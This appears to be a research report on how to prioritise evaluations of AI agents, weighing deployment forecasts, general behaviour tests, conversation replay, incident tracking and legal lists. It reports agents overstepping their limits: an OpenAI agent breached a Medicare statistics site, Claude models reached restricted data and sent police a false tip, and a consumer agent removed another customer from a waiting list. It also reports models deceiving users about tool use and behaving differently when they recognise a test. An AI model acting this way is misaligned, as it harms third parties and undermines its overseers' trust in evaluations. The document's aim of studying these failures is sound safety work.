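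### Agents that act where nobody deployed them

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines in a test run, according to *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026). OpenAI said that the agent accessed aggregate statistics and file names, and that nothing indicated it had reached patients' details. The government learned of the breach only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the breach's direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

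A forecast of where Australian health agencies would deploy agents could not have covered this, because OpenAI was running the agent. A forecast of OpenAI's own uses wouldn't have helped much either, because researching medicine spending looks like a low-stakes task. A builder who correctly predicted that use would probably still have given it low priority.

Claude models have also acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and reached restricted data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In one case, a model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic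 considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal.

Unsanctioned actions can be fairly common under test conditions. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because the institute had turned on internet access and the model's cyber safeguards were off.

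Consumers' agents can cause the same problem, even if the business they deal with hasn't bought an agent. In a case that became public in August, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to get him into a full fitness class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed another customer. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber intelligence agency, adds that the agent could not undo the removal. A patient's assistant could similarly remove someone from a clinic's waiting list for cancer scans.

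*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. In open environments, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. The framework is about agents dealing with other agents, but a clinic has a similar problem when a patient's agent uses its website. The clinic can test its own scheduling agent thoroughly and still have no control over the patient's agent.

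The best reply is that harm depends on what an agent can do once it has access to a system. The information taken from the Medicare site has since become public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). A bank's payments agent could do far more damage without breaking into anything, because the bank has given it access to the money. Deployment is therefore still a good guide to which agents can do serious harm.

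Forecasters can also predict some consumer use by tracking which services allow outside agents, as well as which organisations buy their own. Zocdoc gave a clear signal when it decided to let patients' agents book appointments, but the gym gave none.

Builders can cover part of the remaining risk inside an ordinary evaluation. A test of a hospital's booking agent could include another clinic's calendar that the agent can reach but isn't permitted to change, and count how often the agent changes it. The calendar should be simulated. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

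### Does safe behaviour carry over between fields?

Builders could test once whether an agent respects limits and skip many domain-specific evaluations. That test would also cover settings that nobody forecast. This approach works only if an agent's safety score in one field predicts its score in others.

The strongest evidence that misbehavior carries over from one field to another comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how often such models gave unsafe answers in the field they were trained on, such as medical advice, and in other fields, such as DIY. The rate in the trained field explained about 90–97% of the variation in the rates in other fields. On the statistical scale used for the comparison, an increase in the trained field came with an increase 56–70% as large in the others. *Character as a Latent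 Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for particular traits. Models trained in one field to flatter users or make things up also did so when giving advice on health, careers and car maintenance.

These models differed far more than commercial models usually do. Models trained on good and bad medical advice were 46 to 98 percentage points apart on unsafe medical answers, and gaps that large make models easy to rank. A hospital comparing three agents that nearly always behave well would see much smaller differences, so a general score might rank them in the wrong order.

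A smaller experiment was less conclusive. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 12 models on code and, separately, on medical data, and checked whether each became less truthful. Six did after both kinds of training, four after neither, and two after only one. It is promising that 10 of the 12 models had the same result both times, but with so few models this could be due to chance (p = 0.072).

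Other studies found large differences between topics within a single model. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 complied with 44% of requests overall, but with 8% of those about trafficking and 93% of those about surveillance. *aiXamine* (2026) tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories. The gap was 13.6 points for coping with unfamiliar inputs, so how well safety carries over from one category to another seems to depend on what the test measures.

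All of these results concern what models write, but *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) studied agents that use tools. It trained a safety method on file-handling tools, then tried it on eight other kinds of tool. Attacks succeeded 41–63% of the time overall against unprotected agents, but no more than 13.3% of the time with any kind of tool against protected ones. This shows that safety training carries over to other tools, but it doesn't show that test scores do. A bank would still need to test its payment tools to find out whether attacks on its protected agents succeeded 0% or 13% of the time.

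Developers also doubt that all bad behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary use. After incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic judged the same behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible, though Anthropic is assessing its own product.

Even if an agent's honesty and respect for limits carried over perfectly from one domain to another, it could still fail because it lacked knowledge. An honest agent that always asks permission could offer a heart patient an appointment in three weeks because it didn't recognise the symptoms. General tests are better suited to detecting deception and overstepping, while domain-specific tests are better suited to detecting mistakes that only a nurse or payments clerk would notice.

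Testing directly how well general scores predict domain-specific ones would take fairly little work, because the evaluations already exist. Researchers could run ten commercial agents through three of them: a general test of respect for limits, the simulated bank workflows in FinVault, and Vatanparvar and colleagues' patient conversations. If the general test ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the other two, evaluation builders could safely drop some domain-specific work.

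### Replaying real conversations

A developer can also test a new model on what people asked the old one. In June 2026 OpenAI published a way to do this called deployment simulation (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed.

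The team took a random sample of past conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. If 30 in 100,000 replies showed a given kind, the team forecast the same rate after release. After release, the team ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations to test the forecast.

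For misbehaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the only release where the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). It came closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, and for eight of the 11 whose rates changed a lot. Businesses' forecasts of their own AI use were also most useful when the trend was about to change.

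The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mostly to differences between their replay and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

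The model also has trouble telling replayed conversations from real ones. When the team asked a model to distinguish tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test runs as tests, but only about 5% of replayed conversations, close to the rate for real conversations. Like traditional tests, a simulated hospital or bank would probably be easy to recognise, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

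The method represents present uses well because it samples them in proportion to how common they are. The overall rate of misbehaviour is

*R* = Σ *w*ₛ × *p*ₛ,

where *w*ₛ is the share of conversations that come from setting *s*, and *p*ₛ is how often the model misbehaves there. Replay takes *w*ₛ from the past. If agents haven't yet reached a setting, its *w*ₛ is zero, and the forecast stays the same however badly the model would behave there.

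Suppose that ten in every million past conversations were about renewing prescriptions, and that the new model makes a serious error in 5% of such conversations. Replaying a million past conversations with the new model would produce half an error on average. If a new product then raises the number of renewals to 10,000 per million, there will be 500 errors per million, a thousand times what the replay predicted, even though the model is no worse at renewals. A deployment forecast could supply the new share of renewals, *w*ₛ. But ten old conversations are far too few to measure the error rate, *p*ₛ, so evaluators would still have to write new scenarios.

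Williams and colleagues warn that new applications and tools can make past conversations unrepresentative of future use. Their main sample also excluded business customers on ChatGPT's enterprise plan and the API, where a hospital or bank would probably run an agent.

Agents are also harder to replay than chatbots, because replaying a rebooking on a live calendar could move a real patient's appointment. In a separate experiment with coding agents used by OpenAI's staff, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model asked to pick out the real session chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. A hospital could try this with a copy of its records system, but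 only after agents had worked there long enough to produce sessions to replay.

Even a large replay can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes a partial solution: estimating how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful response and extrapolating from the riskiest ones. When the researchers extrapolated to much larger numbers of prompts, for example from 900 to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This method helps find rare failures in known uses, but it can't cover uses missing from the sample.

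People who build evaluations outside an AI company rarely have access to its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their work with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not accurate enough for a hospital to choose a supplier.

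### Following incidents

Evaluations based on past incidents test for failures that are known to have happened, and people may be more willing to act on the results. In November, about two months after learning of the Medicare breach, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, a larger and faster effect than most benchmark scores have had.

The drawback is that the evaluation always comes after the harm. News of the June breach came out in late September. A builder who started then and needed four to seven months would finish between late January and late April 2027, seven to ten months after the breach. The evaluation could still be worthwhile if the failure keeps happening, but it gives no protection when agents first enter a setting.

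Incident records also depend heavily on which companies publish them. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, researchers had an AI agent search public documents, and it found 24 incidents with enough detail to include. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's agents are very unlikely to be seven times as dangerous as OpenAI's, so the gap probably reflects how much each company discloses. The researchers say they can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept private.

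OpenAI has acknowledged that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to CTech. Australia plans standards that would require companies to notify the government of incidents quickly. Those reports would be much more useful to people who build evaluations if they recorded the agent's task, what it could access and whether anyone had approved the action.

Researchers have also forecast the number of incidents. A statistical model based on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, projects that recorded incidents will grow six- to elevenfold by 2030. It assumes that the expected number grows by a constant factor each year. When its developers tested it on 2022–2024, it didn't always beat a forecast that simply extended the recent average, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged.

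A forecast of recorded incidents can rise more than actual harm does. If real incidents tripled and each became twice as likely to enter the database, the count would rise sixfold. The forecast also divides incidents by type of risk, such as misuse or misinformation. That may help a regulator decide how many investigators to hire, but it doesn't help someone building evaluations decide whether to test agents that handle refunds or agents that handle prescriptions.

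Incidents are more useful for deciding what to put in an evaluation. Someone already building a test of appointment booking could use the fitness-class case to write a scenario in which the only way to get an earlier slot is to remove another patient.

### Following the law

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act gives builders a ready-made list of high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and essential services. Companies that supply AI for these uses must assess its risks, test it and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

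A legal deadline has two advantages over a forecast. People building evaluations know the date in advance, and suppliers have to do some testing, so it is more likely that someone will use a good evaluation. A builder who starts from scratch now could finish one by the Annex III date, with little time to spare.

However, the list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act is a poor match for where agents are going first. It doesn't clearly include any of the eight settings in finance, healthcare and infrastructure that agents have already reached or will probably reach by the end of 2027. It covers judging a person's creditworthiness but exempts detecting financial fraud, and it doesn't mention refunds, payments or routine appointments. It does cover emergency triage and safety components in the electricity supply, where agents are likely to arrive later.

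Annex III of the EU AI Act mostly concerns judgments about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, but many agents will cause harm through actions, such as paying the wrong supplier. The Act also exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a decision, unless they profile people. An agent that only gathers documents for a loan officer might therefore be exempt, even if the officer never checks for documents it left out.

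The European Commission can add uses to the list. The criteria for adding a use include how autonomously a system acts and how widely people use it or are likely to use it. Judging likely use requires a deployment forecast, so good forecasts could improve the legal list as well as the builder's own list.

### Which method should lead?

The choice depends mainly on whether agents have arrived, who has the data and how long an evaluation takes to build.

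| Method | Should lead when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting by setting | Agents haven't arrived, the evaluation takes months to build and a mistake would do serious harm | Misses agents that nobody deployed there |
| Testing general behaviour | The same agent will work in many settings, or nobody can predict where it will act | Misses errors that need expert knowledge to spot |
| Replaying real use | Agents are already in routine use and the builder has their records | Misses new settings and very rare failures |
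| Following incidents | The same failure keeps happening, or a new kind of failure appears | Comes after the harm and depends on disclosure |
| Following legal lists | A deadline is near and suppliers need a test to comply | Omits many actions that agents take |

Large AI companies can use all five methods. They have past conversations to replay, and their models are used in thousands of settings, so general tests and replay should probably get most of their evaluation budget. An outside group with no records can add the most by building tests for high-stakes settings where agents aren't used yet, because a company's past conversations contain little about them.

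Suppose an outside group has $2 million for a year. One reasonable split would be:

- $0.3 million for general tests of honesty and respect for limits, including systems the agent can reach but shouldn't touch.
- $0.8 million for a full evaluation of the setting that the priority rule ranks highest.
- $0.4 million for the cheap first stages of two other evaluations.
- $0.2 million to help a hospital or bank that already uses agents replay its own sessions.
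- $0.3 million in reserve for incidents.

The legal list takes almost no effort to consult, so the group could use it to choose between settings that rank about equally. These amounts are illustrative. If general scores predicted domain-specific ones closely, the group should move money from the domain-specific evaluations to the general tests. If AI cut the time needed to build an evaluation to a few weeks, early forecasts would be worth less and the group should keep a larger reserve.

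The group also needs a date for releasing the reserve, or the money may sit unused while agents are deployed elsewhere. If no incident has required the reserve after nine months, it could fund the second stage of whichever evaluation has reached its trigger.
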